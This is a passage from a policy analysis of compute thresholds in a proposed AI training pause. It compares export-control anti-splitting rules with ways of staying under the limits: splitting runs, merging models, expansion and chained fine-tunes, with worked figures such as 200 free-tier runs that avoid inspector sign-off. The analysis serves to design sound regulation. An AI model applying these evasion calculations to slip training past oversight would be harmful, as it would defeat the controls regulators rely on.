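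Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pre-training. Most of the work is generating attempts at a task, and a site can do that with a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. According to Epoch AI, INTELLECT-2, a project that further trained a 32-billion-parameter model, used more than 800 nodes to generate attempts. Those nodes did about four times as much computation as the nodes that updated the parameters. A rule that counted only the updating would cover about a fifth of the total.

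Large companies may also split runs for reasons unrelated to regulation. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* distinguishes community projects from runs that one company spreads over several of its own data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a run across a dozen sites with a combined power of 10 gigawatts, more than any single location could easily supply. A large company can pay for fast dedicated connections between its sites. If a regulator counted each site's computation separately, the company could get several allowances for one model, even if it split the run only to get enough power.

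### Models trained apart and then combined

The sites could communicate even less if they trained complete models independently and combined them only at the end. The simplest method is weight merging, in which the developer averages the parameters of several models to get one model of the same size.

Merging is unlikely to work on models that started from different random parameters. The tenth neuron in one has no particular relation to the tenth neuron in the other, so averaging the two models produces mostly noise. The models need to share a starting point, and even then they can drift too far apart to merge. Rahman compares training to walking downhill. If two copies descend into neighboring valleys, the point halfway between them may be on the hill, where the merged model performs worse than either copy.

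Research on DiLoCo suggests that training several copies separately and merging them once is a poor substitute for a single run. If DiLoCo's outer optimizer had no momentum and simply applied the average difference, each round would be a weight merge, so merging once is like running DiLoCo with a single exchange at the end. Douillard and colleagues got much better models with momentum than with plain averaging. Charles and colleagues found that beyond H = 1, the loss rises as exchanges become less frequent, though more slowly for larger models. The longest gap they tried was 300 steps. Covenant-72B took more than 110,000 steps, so training its copies separately and merging them once would mean a gap hundreds of times longer.

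In Branch-Train-MiX, a method Sukhbaatar and colleagues proposed in 2024, a developer trains a "seed" model, copies it several times and trains each copy on a different subject, such as mathematics or programming. The copies don't need to exchange data during these runs. The developer then combines them into a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The feed-forward layers of each copy, which hold a large share of the parameters, stay separate as experts, and the developer averages the remaining layers. A final round of training teaches the new model which expert to use for which token.

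This avoids some of the damage from averaging, but the computation still doesn't add up as it does when runs are done in sequence. Suppose the seed, four specialists and the final round each take 9 × 10^21 FLOP. Every run is in the free tier, and the total is 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP. A mathematics question benefits mainly from the seed, the mathematics specialist and the final round, which account for half of that. The programming specialist's training may help a little, through the averaged layers or when the model consults two experts. The resulting model is broader, but probably weaker in any one subject than a model trained on that subject in a single run of 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

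The parts are also less independent than the method's name suggests. All the copies start from one seed model, which must itself fit under the threshold, and someone has to train the combined model at the end. Seferis and Fist, who list the method as a possible form of structuring, say nobody knows whether it would work for frontier models or how efficient it would be.

### Growing a small model into a larger one

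In model expansion, a developer adds parameters to a small trained model and continues training. The new parameters can be derived from existing ones, for instance by duplicating layers, or initialized separately. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it is already trained.

Pistillo and Villalobos report that expansion saves between 20 and 76 percent of the training computation, based on about half a dozen studies of different techniques. The 76 percent figure is a single result for an image model called DeiT-B. The same technique saved 39 percent on the language model BERT-Base and 60 percent on GPT-Base. Another technique saved 45 percent on BERT-Base and 23 percent on GPT2-Medium. Most of these models have at most a few hundred million parameters, so applying the results to a model trained with about 10^24 FLOP is a large extrapolation.

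If the savings did hold at that size, a run at the Strict Threshold could match a from-scratch run of between 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP (with a 20 percent saving) and 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP (with a 76 percent saving). The developer must also train the small model, but that can take little computation. In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos reproduce, training the small model took 1 percent of the total computation, and the expanded model needed about half the usual amount.

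A developer can use expansion to split training sequentially, training a small model in one run and the larger model expanded from it in the next. A regulator who added up the computation from both runs would still underestimate the larger model's capability, because expansion reduces the total computation needed to reach a given capability. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering the threshold for expanded models to account for this reduction.

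### A run of 10^25 FLOP in parts

Suppose a developer wants to train a model that would take 10^25 FLOP in a single run, ten times the Strict Threshold. Keeping every part below 10^24 FLOP requires at least eleven parts, because ten equal parts would each land exactly on the limit. Under the MIRI draft, however, parts just below that limit still need the inspectors' signatures. To avoid needing signatures, the developer must keep every part below 10^22 FLOP, which requires at least 1,001 parts.

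Running these parts in sequence would produce almost the same model as the single run. But 10^25 FLOP would take about 20 years on sixteen H100s at full rated speed, no matter how many parts the run is split into. Rahman estimates that the longest sensible run would be about two years, even if a pause slowed progress considerably, because a developer who started later with better chips and algorithms would overtake anyone who took longer.

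A large data center doesn't have this problem. With 16,000 H100s at full speed, the whole sequence would take about a week, and each part would last roughly ten minutes. Inspectors would monitor such a facility under the MIRI draft, but the draft doesn't clearly ban splitting runs.

To stay outside monitored facilities, a developer therefore has to use many small clusters that run at the same time and communicate with each other. With 1,001 clusters of sixteen H100s, the run would again take about a week at full speed. MIRI puts the price of each cluster at roughly $500,000, so the chips would cost about $500 million. Using fewer clusters, with each doing several parts of the run, would be cheaper but slower.

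That estimate assumes that splitting wastes nothing. Under Epoch AI's rule of thumb, n copies need about n^0.195 times as much computation as one, since 8^0.195 is 1.5. To match the single run while keeping each copy's share below a threshold T, the developer needs:

n × T > 10^25 × n^0.195

For T = 10^24, this raises the minimum from eleven copies to eighteen. For T = 10^22, the minimum rises from 1,001 to about 5,300, and the chips would cost about $2.7 billion. The estimate for T = 10^22 is very uncertain because it extrapolates a pattern measured on eight copies to thousands. Using fewer copies for several runs each would also reduce the penalty.

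Memory is another obstacle. Charles and colleagues use the common rule that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. At 10^25 FLOP, that gives a model with roughly 290 billion parameters. Training usually takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so this model would need 4.6 terabytes, but sixteen H100s have only 1.3 terabytes. The developer would have to divide the model among clusters or train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. Rahman, whose simulations also extrapolate far beyond published experiments, treats this and the drift between copies as major losses in large distributed runs.

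Premise 1 of the argument against the cap is that capability depends on all the computation behind a model, however many runs it is split into. This is therefore nearly exact for runs done in sequence. For parallel runs, total computation overstates capability, modestly for a handful of copies and by an unknown amount for thousands. The premise is weakest for models trained separately, where much of the computation may not help with a given task. With expansion, total computation can instead understate the final model's capability.

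Premise 4, that splitting is less of a burden than complying or abstaining, depends mostly on the hardware the developer can use. With a large cluster, a sequence of runs costs almost nothing extra, so the premise easily holds. With only small clusters, the developer must either spend decades training or use hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips, accept a worse model, and run a network of sites that someone may discover. These burdens come from the limit on unmonitored clusters, not from the training threshold. A pause that adopted the FLOP thresholds without the cluster limit would therefore let anyone with a large data center split runs at almost no extra cost.

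## Split shipments and redesigned goods in export control

Export and customs officials can't check every small transaction, so they let many through without a license or a duty, and some traders split large transactions to qualify. Trade law is in one respect a closer comparison for pre-authorized training than the rules on cash, because splitting an export order can avoid a license that the government might have refused, while splitting a bank deposit avoids a report.

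### Exemptions for small orders

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. License Exception LVS, for "shipments of limited value", lets exporters send small amounts of some of these goods to approved countries without a license. Each kind of goods has a classification number, and each kind that qualifies for the exception has a dollar limit.

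The dollar limit applies to the foreign buyer's whole order, not to each box. Suppose the limit for a certain valve is $5,000 and a customer orders $12,000 worth. The exporter can't send three boxes worth $4,000 each, because "Orders may not be split to meet the applicable LVS dollar limits." An order for $4,500 can travel in two boxes because its total is under the limit. Another clause forbids exporters and buyers to "structure or adjust orders" to fit the limit, so a customer can't avoid it by placing three small orders from the start.

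To enforce these clauses, an official has to show that several orders were really one, or that someone sized them to fit under the limit. LVS also has a yearly limit that requires no such proof. In a calendar year, one recipient can't receive more than 12 times the order limit in goods of one classification, even if the goods pass through several intermediaries. For the valves, that is $60,000. The yearly limit doesn't prevent splitting, but it restricts how much a buyer can gain from undetected splitting. The LVS text doesn't specify whether sales by different exporters count together, and an exporter would normally know only about its own sales.

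The State Department has a stricter exemption for military equipment parts. eCFR's *Exemptions of general applicability* allows a company to export up to $500 of parts per transaction without a license, and the company "shall not split orders" to stay within that limit. It can make at most 24 such shipments a year to the same user, or $12,000 in total. The parts must support equipment the government has already allowed the company to export, and they must not improve what the equipment can do. A similar condition for post-training would permit repairs to an existing model and forbid upgrades, but an inspector would find it much harder to distinguish repairs from upgrades in a model than in military equipment.

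Little public evidence shows how often exporters break either set of rules. A company that uses an exemption doesn't apply for permission, so there are no refusals to count. However, a company using the defense exemption must file shipping data or a notification letter, and must name the exemption on the shipping documents. Officials can therefore look for suspicious patterns in shipments they never approved. Inspectors would not have that information about the free tier in the MIRI draft, where developers file no reports.

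### Small parcels at customs

The customs exemption for small parcels concerns imports, and there are much better figures on its use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Imports and the Section 321 (De Minimis) Exemption* (2025), Congress created it in 1938 for goods worth up to $1, to save officials from spending more on collecting a duty than the duty was worth. Congress raised the limit several times, reaching $800 in 2015. (An export rule about the controlled content of foreign-made goods is also called "de minimis", but it works differently.)

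The statute, as GovInfo publishes it, denies the exemption when someone divides "a single order or contract" and sends the goods "in separate lots" to obtain it. Under the regulation in CustomsMobile's *Importations not over $800*, officials exempt up to $800 of goods that one person imports on one day, unless they have reason to believe that someone divided an order "for the express purpose of securing free entry" or of avoiding another law. Under a ruling that TariffLens reproduces, officials treat parcels that travel together as one importation if they have the same recipient. There is no yearly limit, so a person with enough separate orders could import $800 of exempt goods every day, or $292,000 a year.

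US customs counted about 134 million exempt shipments in the 2015 fiscal year and about 1.36 billion in 2024. Much of the growth came from online retailers such as Temu and Shein, which mailed purchases from China directly to American customers, so these counts don't measure illegal splitting. A company that sends 1,000 shirts worth $10 each to an American warehouse owes duty on a $10,000 import. If it instead waits until 1,000 people have each ordered a shirt, it can mail 1,000 exempt parcels. The anti-splitting clause doesn't apply because nobody has divided an order.

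This resembles the case in which an unconnected laboratory continues to train a published checkpoint. In both cases, each transaction is genuine, but together they defeat the purpose of the limit. A stricter reading of "single order" would not have helped customs officials much.

President Trump instead suspended the exemption, for goods from China and Hong Kong in May 2025 and for goods from all other countries on 29 August 2025, citing drug smuggling as well as lost duties. Congress has also repealed the general $800 allowance, effective July 2027, so the March 2026 text of the statute on CustomsMobile still contains it. A regulator could likewise abolish a free tier for training, but it would then have to review every small project.

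### A yearly allowance for chips

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses for exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* exempted small buyers. It measured purchases in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's TPP is about 15,840.

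Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. The rule didn't limit the number of orders or shipments, so dividing a purchase didn't change how much a buyer could receive. It also closed two gaps that the LVS text leaves open or unclear. Sales by all exporters counted toward the same allowance, and the "buyer" was the ultimate parent company, so subsidiaries didn't get their own allowances.

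| Exemption | Limit on each order or shipment | Yearly limit for one recipient |
|---|---|---|
| LVS | A dollar amount for each kind of goods | 12 times that amount |
| Defense parts | $500 | 24 shipments |
| Small parcels, before the suspension | $800 per person per day | None |
| Chips under the Diffusion Rule | None | 26.9 million TPP, from all exporters |

Exporters could not see what a buyer had bought from others, so the buyer had to certify that it had not used up its allowance. Exporters sent these certificates to BIS, which could add up the sales. Exporters also had to announce any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s) in advance. The system still depended on buyers being honest about who owned them.

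The exporter notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* described the allowance as well below what the most advanced models need for training. The allowance was reasonable for a rule about frontier competition in 2025, but it would be far too generous for a pause. At full rated speed, 1,700 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about a week. The allowance also renewed every January, while chips from earlier years kept working, so a buyer could have 5,100 after three years. A yearly training allowance would have the same weakness, because a developer could use one year's allowance on a model, save the weights, and continue training with the next year's.

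Two days before the 15 May 2025 deadline for exporters to comply with the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Officials had been considering a smaller exception of 500 chips, according to Finance News Network's *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs*. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reported that a later draft rule, which the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026, would have sped up approval for orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a May decision by Congress's audit office, found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, although the department was acting as if it were not.

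BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded the rule, effective 19 November 2026, and noted that nobody had ever enforced it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the small-buyer exception among the parts removed. Of these four exemptions, that exception was the best drafted to prevent splitting, but there is no record of whether it would have worked.

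### The A800 and the H800

An anti-splitting clause has no effect on a seller who changes the product. Nvidia did this openly after the first American controls on AI chips, which the Commerce Department issued on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a license for China if it reached both of two limits:

- a processing performance of 4,800, calculated in the same way as TPP
- a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second to other chips

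The second limit was aimed at large training runs, which depend on fast connections between chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. Within about a month, the company announced the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. In March 2023 it added the H800, a similarly modified version of the more powerful H100.

| Chip | Processing performance | Transfer rate (GB/s) | License for China under the 2022 rule | Under the 2023 rule |
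|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,840 | 400 | No | Yes |

The H800 had more than three times the permitted processing performance but was still legal to sell, because the control applied only to chips that reached both limits. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that four Chinese internet companies had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the base for DeepSeek-R1, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers had to arrange the training around the slower connections, so the limit probably hindered them somewhat. But MIRI estimates that R1 still exceeded the Strict Threshold, and the H800s complied with the export rules when they went on sale.

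The Commerce Department announced a new rule on 17 October 2023 and published it eight days later, according to Visual Compliance's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024). The rule dropped the transfer rate as a criterion. A chip now needed a license if its TPP was 4,800 or more, which covered both of Nvidia's redesigned chips. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 but below 4,800 also needed one if its "performance density", the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, was at least 5.92.

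The density test covers splitting the chip itself. An A100 has an area of 826 square millimeters, so its density is about 6.0. If a company sold half an A100 as a separate chip, the TPP would drop to 2,496, well below 4,800. But the area would also halve, so the density would stay at 6.0, and a buyer could not escape the control by ordering twice as many half-sized chips. FLOP per run lacks this property, since cutting a run in half also halves the number the regulator compares with the threshold.

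Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, and sold it to China from 2024. It had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, each just under a limit in a lower tier of the 2023 rule (2,400 and 3.2). The H20 was much weaker at calculation than an H800, but it had fast memory, which helps a trained model generate text. The government began requiring a license for it in April 2025 and later allowed sales to resume. In January 2026, BIS adopted a threshold for China that also counted memory speed, agreeing to consider applications case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. According to Pillsbury, this covers chips up to Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, so the rule measured chips more completely but set much higher limits.

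Splitting and redesign need different remedies. Officials can counter a split order by adding the parts together, because the goods stay the same. Adding up orders for the redesigned A800 would have achieved nothing in 2022, because the chip was uncontrolled in any quantity. The government had to change what it measured, which took about a year, and it could not recall the chips Nvidia had already sold.

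Both problems arise in AI training. A developer can split a run of 10^25 FLOP into smaller runs, or change the product by getting more capability from 10^24 FLOP through better algorithms or by expanding a smaller model. Counting every run correctly will not reveal that gain in capability. Drafters of a pause could reduce the delay in responding to such changes by letting someone revise the limits quickly, as the MIRI draft does.

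Rules for AI training could also shift the burden of proof. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that, since January 2025, the Commerce Department has presumed that certain chips made with advanced processes are controlled unless the supplier can show otherwise. In November 2026 the department narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption. A similar presumption could treat a run that starts from another run's weights as part of the same undertaking, but it would be harsh on small developers who build on published models.

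### Parcels and training runs

The clauses in trade law depend on facts about an order. The buyer and the seller each have a record of it, the carrier has a shipping document, and an investigator can compare them. When a company trains a model in its own data center, it is both buyer and seller. Its plans may also be unsettled, because researchers often look at the results of one run before deciding whether to continue. There may be no document in which the company orders a 10^25 FLOP model.

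The rule for valuing a parcel is easier to apply to AI training. LVS uses the selling price or the American market price, whichever is higher, so a seller can't qualify by writing a low figure on the invoice. The MIRI draft's rule on number formats is a similar precaution. Unlike shipments of valves, though, training runs add up only if one builds on the other.

Export-control limits are harder to apply to models because models can be copied. A valve that goes to one factory is not available to another, so a limit for each recipient also limits what all recipients have. A developer, however, can send a checkpoint to ten laboratories and keep the original. Suppose the first run took 9 × 10^21 FLOP and each laboratory adds another 9 × 10^21. Together they have used 9.9 × 10^22 FLOP, but each of the ten models has only 1.8 × 10^22 behind it. Counting by company would give 9 × 10^21, which understates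 the compute behind each model and falls below the 10^22 threshold. Counting the whole group's compute would overstate it. The relevant total is the compute used for a model and its lineage, the earlier runs from which its weights descend. Neither a yearly limit on recipients nor a ban on dividing orders measures that total.

With a model checkpoint, officials also lose the chance to intervene in transit. BIS can stop an export at any stage and can order the return of goods already on a ship. But a checkpoint can reach another country in hours, and deleting one copy leaves the others intact.

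Export controls on chip shipments left a gap, because a Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could still rent them in a data center elsewhere. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier government advice that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology". The November 2026 rule changed this. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was meant to prevent companies from getting around the controls through data centers in third countries.

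A supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to a company based in China or another listed country. The control can also apply to chips already in place if the data center changes whom it serves, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule is much closer to regulating training than LVS is, because it concerns what people do with the hardware after delivery. WilmerHale's lawyers suggest that the government may be claiming more power than the current statute gives it, since it had earlier asked Congress for a law on remote access.

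The rule also guards against splitting by counting capacity at several "linked" data centers together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that sites can be linked digitally if they share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. Sites that train one model in parallel and exchange updates would find it hard to deny that they are linked. But TPP measures speed, so limiting it doesn't restrict how long the chips run. At full rated speed, 760 H100s would take about 15 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and they could then keep running. If one site finishes its part of the training and passes the checkpoint to another, the two may never have operated as a single resource. A regulator would have to track the weights between sites to connect those runs.

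## Chaining permitted fine-tunes and combining classes

A developer can also reach a forbidden model by post-training an existing one in several rounds, each small enough to be legal. Unlike the pieces of a split run, each round can be a complete project with its own data and purpose. The developer can start from a model that somebody else trained, perhaps with more computation than the pause would now allow.

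Whether this matters depends on how much post-training can change a model. Pistillo and Villalobos describe fine-tuning as a minor adjustment that typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation of pre-training and rarely alters general capabilities, but some companies now do far more post-training than that.

### A commercial model built by further training

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one such model. Cursor makes a code editor with an AI assistant, and it built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them on each token. Cursor first continued the pre-training on data that was mostly code, ending with a short round of fine-tuning on coding tasks. It then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming problems, rewarding correct and concise code. If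 Kimi predated the agreement, the MIRI draft would treat all of this as post-training, including the continued pre-training.

The launch announcement didn't mention Kimi, so customers could not have learned from it that most of the model's early training had happened at another company. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, a developer found an internal model name that revealed the use of Kimi, and a co-founder of Cursor then acknowledged the omission. Moonshot did not object, and said in a statement reproduced in Willison (2026) that Cursor had access through an authorized commercial partnership.

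Particle.news reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said about a quarter of Composer 2's training compute came from the Kimi base. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as all the training before it.

The FLOP figures are partly guesswork. Digital Applied (2026) gives 15.5 trillion training tokens for Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, so the usual formula yields 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13), or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Moonshot then trained K2 further to make K2.5. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a Cursor chart that gives the two stages equal shares, which would put K2.5 at about 6 × 10^24. On that basis, Cursor added about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to make Composer 2. If Robinson's quarter covered only the K2 stage, Cursor added about 9 × 10^24. Both figures are at least roughly a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit for one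 post-training run.

For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor's share rose to 85 percent, according to BestHub. That is 5.7 times the base, compared with three times for Composer 2. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the new model starts from the same Kimi checkpoint, so the company seems to have redone the further training at a larger scale instead of continuing from Composer 2. Cursor worked in a few big stages, and nobody has published a model built from dozens of small ones at this scale. But splitting a stage into consecutive runs adds little overhead if each run passes on its full training state.

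### How much reinforcement learning adds

Cursor tested its models with its own harness, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

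Composer 2 beat its base model, Kimi, by 25 points on CursorBench, a private test made from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.9 on it, so further training had brought an open model close to the frontier on this kind of work. The extra training helped most on tasks that resembled it. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 had almost no advantage over the 73.0 that Moonshot reported for Kimi using a different harness.

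Composer 1.5 gives a rough measure of how much reinforcement learning alone improves a model. Cursor reportedly used about 20 times as much computation on reinforcement learning for this model as for Composer 1, and the scores rose by 6 to 9 points, or about 5 to 7 points for every tenfold increase in computation. Composer 2 improved by another 8 to 17 points, but Cursor had also continued the pre-training, and its report doesn't separate the two effects.

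If gains depend on multiples of computation, a chain of equal runs has diminishing returns. Going from one run to ten might add 5 to 7 points. The next ten runs only double the total computation and might add about 2 points. But this pattern comes from two versions of one company's product, so it is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

The order of the stages also matters. Cursor made three versions of a smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, with different amounts of continued pre-training, then gave each the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions with a lower loss before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. Three versions of one model are weak evidence, but they suggest that one permitted stage can make the next more productive. A regulator who looked only at the FLOP of the reinforcement learning run would miss this effect.

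Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities. Some have argued that it mostly makes a model more reliable at giving right answers it could already produce. A common check is the best-of-K score, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of K attempts. If reinforcement learning only improved reliability, the average score would rise and best-of-K would stay about the same. On its own test sets, Cursor found that both rose throughout training. Even if the skeptics are right, there would still be reason to limit such training during a pause, because a model that completes a dangerous task nearly every time is more of a threat than one that manages it once in fifty attempts.

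A long chain of fine-tuning runs would require a steady supply of harder problems as well as computation, or the model would learn very little from the later runs. As Composer 2.5 trained, it began to solve most of its practice problems, so Cursor had to keep selecting or creating harder ones. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2.

### Twenty runs under the MIRI limit

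Suppose a developer starts with an open model that took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, MIRI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1. It puts the model through twenty rounds of post-training at 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, always starting from the latest weights. Every round respects the limit of 10^23. The total is:

20 × (9 × 10^22) = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

This is eighteen times the limit for one post-training run and almost twice what the draft allows for an entirely new model. At full rated speed, 1,000 H100s would finish in about three weeks, while sixteen would need 3.6 years.

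Inspectors would see all twenty runs, since each is above 10^22 FLOP and needs their signatures. The draft by Scher and colleagues doesn't expressly require a developer to name the starting model, but inspectors could find it in the training code, or compare the finished model from one run with the starting model of the next. Either inspector can withhold approval, and the draft doesn't limit them to a fixed list of reasons, so an inspector who noticed the chain could stop it at the second run.

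The developer could avoid the signatures by doing 200 runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, each in the free tier. Inspectors at a monitored data center might still notice the runs, because Article VII allows the technical body to require declarations of what the chips are doing. But the inspectors would have no clear grounds to object.

Nothing in Articles II to XV adds the runs together. The definition of post-training refers to "a training run", and the limit applies to each one. The commentary, however, describes the thresholds as limits on the "total operations used to train an AI" and says the post-training limit is meant to prevent large modifications of existing models. An inspector could cite both passages to argue for counting the whole chain. But read literally, the first passage would also count the original 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would rule out even the first round of post-training. The inspector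 would therefore have to argue for adding up only the post-training operations, a total the draft never mentions.

Article VIII comes closest to an anti-avoidance clause. It restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". That might cover a new technique for linking small runs, but chaining ordinary fine-tunes doesn't require one.

The technical body could also respond to what the model can do, regardless of how the developer divided the training. Article XIII lets it test models from declared runs, and Article IV lets it pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. But it isn't required to use these powers, and they help only after someone has built a model with such capabilities.

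### When the baseline moves

A regulator might instead limit further training to a percentage of the computation already used to train a model. This scales the allowance to the model's size, but it fails badly if each fine-tune raises the baseline for the next.

Suppose each change may use up to a third of the computation behind the model being changed. A model that starts with C₀ FLOP has 4/3 × C₀ after one change. The second change can use a third of this larger amount, and so on:

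Cₙ = C₀ × (4/3)ⁿ

After eight changes, the multiplier is (4/3)^8, or 9.99. A model that began with 10^24 FLOP could reach a total of almost 10^25, though no change exceeded the permitted third. A lower percentage only slows the growth. At 15 percent, the total passes ten times the original after seventeen changes.

Fixing the baseline means calculating the third from the original model every time. That stops the compounding, but the total can still grow unless the regulator also adds up the changes instead of testing each one alone. The table shows the largest permitted total as a multiple of C₀.

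| Number of changes | Moving baseline | Fixed baseline, each change tested alone | Fixed baseline, changes added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 3.16 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 9.99 | 3.67 | 1.33 |

The rule must also identify the original model, which can be difficult. Moonshot apparently used about as much computation to turn Kimi K2 into K2.5 as it had used on K2. If K2 is the baseline, K2.5 was already far over a one-third limit before Cursor trained it further. If K2.5 is the baseline, Cursor's allowance is twice as large as it would be with K2. A developer would prefer the latest model that the regulator accepts as a baseline, so the drafters need to set the baseline by date or by some other test that the developer can't influence.

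### The one-third, 3 × 10^25 and 15 percent rules

The European Commission (2025) set a threshold of one third in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. The threshold determines when a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on the legal duties of a provider, the company responsible for a model on the EU market. It doesn't limit how much training the company can do. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the duties apply when a modification uses more than a third of "the original model's training compute", and that the Commission expects most fine-tuning to use less. Cursor's contribution to Composer 2 was about nine times the threshold.

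A company that modifies a model may not know how much computation was used to train it. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the company can't estimate the figure either, it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. These fallbacks are fixed, which makes them safer than a percentage in one respect, but they may have little to do with the size of the actual model.

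According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the new provider's documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification, but if the model has systemic risk, the provider must meet all the duties for such models.

The original developer can't use the one-third rule to have its fine-tuned model treated as a new one. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the rule applies only to downstream companies, and that any later changes by the original provider, including fine-tuning, are part of the same model's lifecycle. A chain of downstream companies is harder to classify. If "original model" means the model each company received, eight unconnected companies could together multiply the computation by ten without any of them becoming a provider. If it means the first model in the chain, the baseline is fixed, but it would still be unclear whether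 one company's changes count toward the next company's total.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, set an absolute compute threshold for fine-tuning. A "covered model" was one that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, created another covered model. The fine-tuning threshold stayed the same however often a developer changed the model, so it couldn't compound. But the definition that Pistillo and Villalobos quote doesn't mention adding successive rounds, so two rounds of 2 × 10^25 FLOP might each have stayed below the threshold despite exceeding it together.

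The bill had a larger gap below its compute threshold, because the fine-tuning rule applied only if the starting model was already covered. A developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then fine-tuned it with another 9 × 10^25. On Pistillo and Villalobos' reading, neither step would have produced a covered model, although the total was 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning toward a threshold once it exceeds 15 percent of the computation used to train the model, "in one instance or in the aggregate". The other rules don't add up successive fine-tunes in this way, which prevents a developer from avoiding the threshold by dividing a large change into small ones. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to exempt fine-tuning below 15 percent because Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models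 alone, and no regulator could track them all.

They derived the percentage from a scaling law in the Chinchilla paper, a 2022 study of how best to divide computation between model size and data. The steps are:

1. Repeated measurements of the loss vary by about 1 percent (one standard deviation).
2. To be 95 percent sure that a model has improved, the loss should therefore fall by about 2 percent, to 0.98 of its old value.
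3. Loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.15.
4. The computation must therefore grow by a factor of 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144.

This is an increase of 14.4 percent, which they rounded up to 15. The calculation gives the smallest improvement that a regulator could reliably detect, which isn't the same as the smallest that matters. If better measurements cut the variation in half, the same method would give about 7 percent.

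A more serious problem is that the scaling law describes pre-training loss, while developers usually post-train a model to do something other than predict text. Reinforcement learning on programming problems can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting a newspaper article. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves show three families of models whose test scores improved after fine-tuning with less than 10 percent of the original computation. They also cite a technique called UL2R that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent. So 15 percent is too generous if the regulator is worried about a particular dangerous skill.

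The 15 percent figure could be too strict for general ability. Some of the loss never goes away, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The law is meant to describe only the part that training can reduce. If that part were half of the total, a 2 percent fall in total loss would need a 4 percent fall in the reducible half, which would take 31 percent more computation under the same formula. The 15 percent figure is best treated as a reasonable starting point, and the aggregation clause as the more valuable part of the proposal.

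The rules give very different results for the twenty-run chain, which starts from a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP behind it:

| Rule | Limit for this model | When the chain crosses it |
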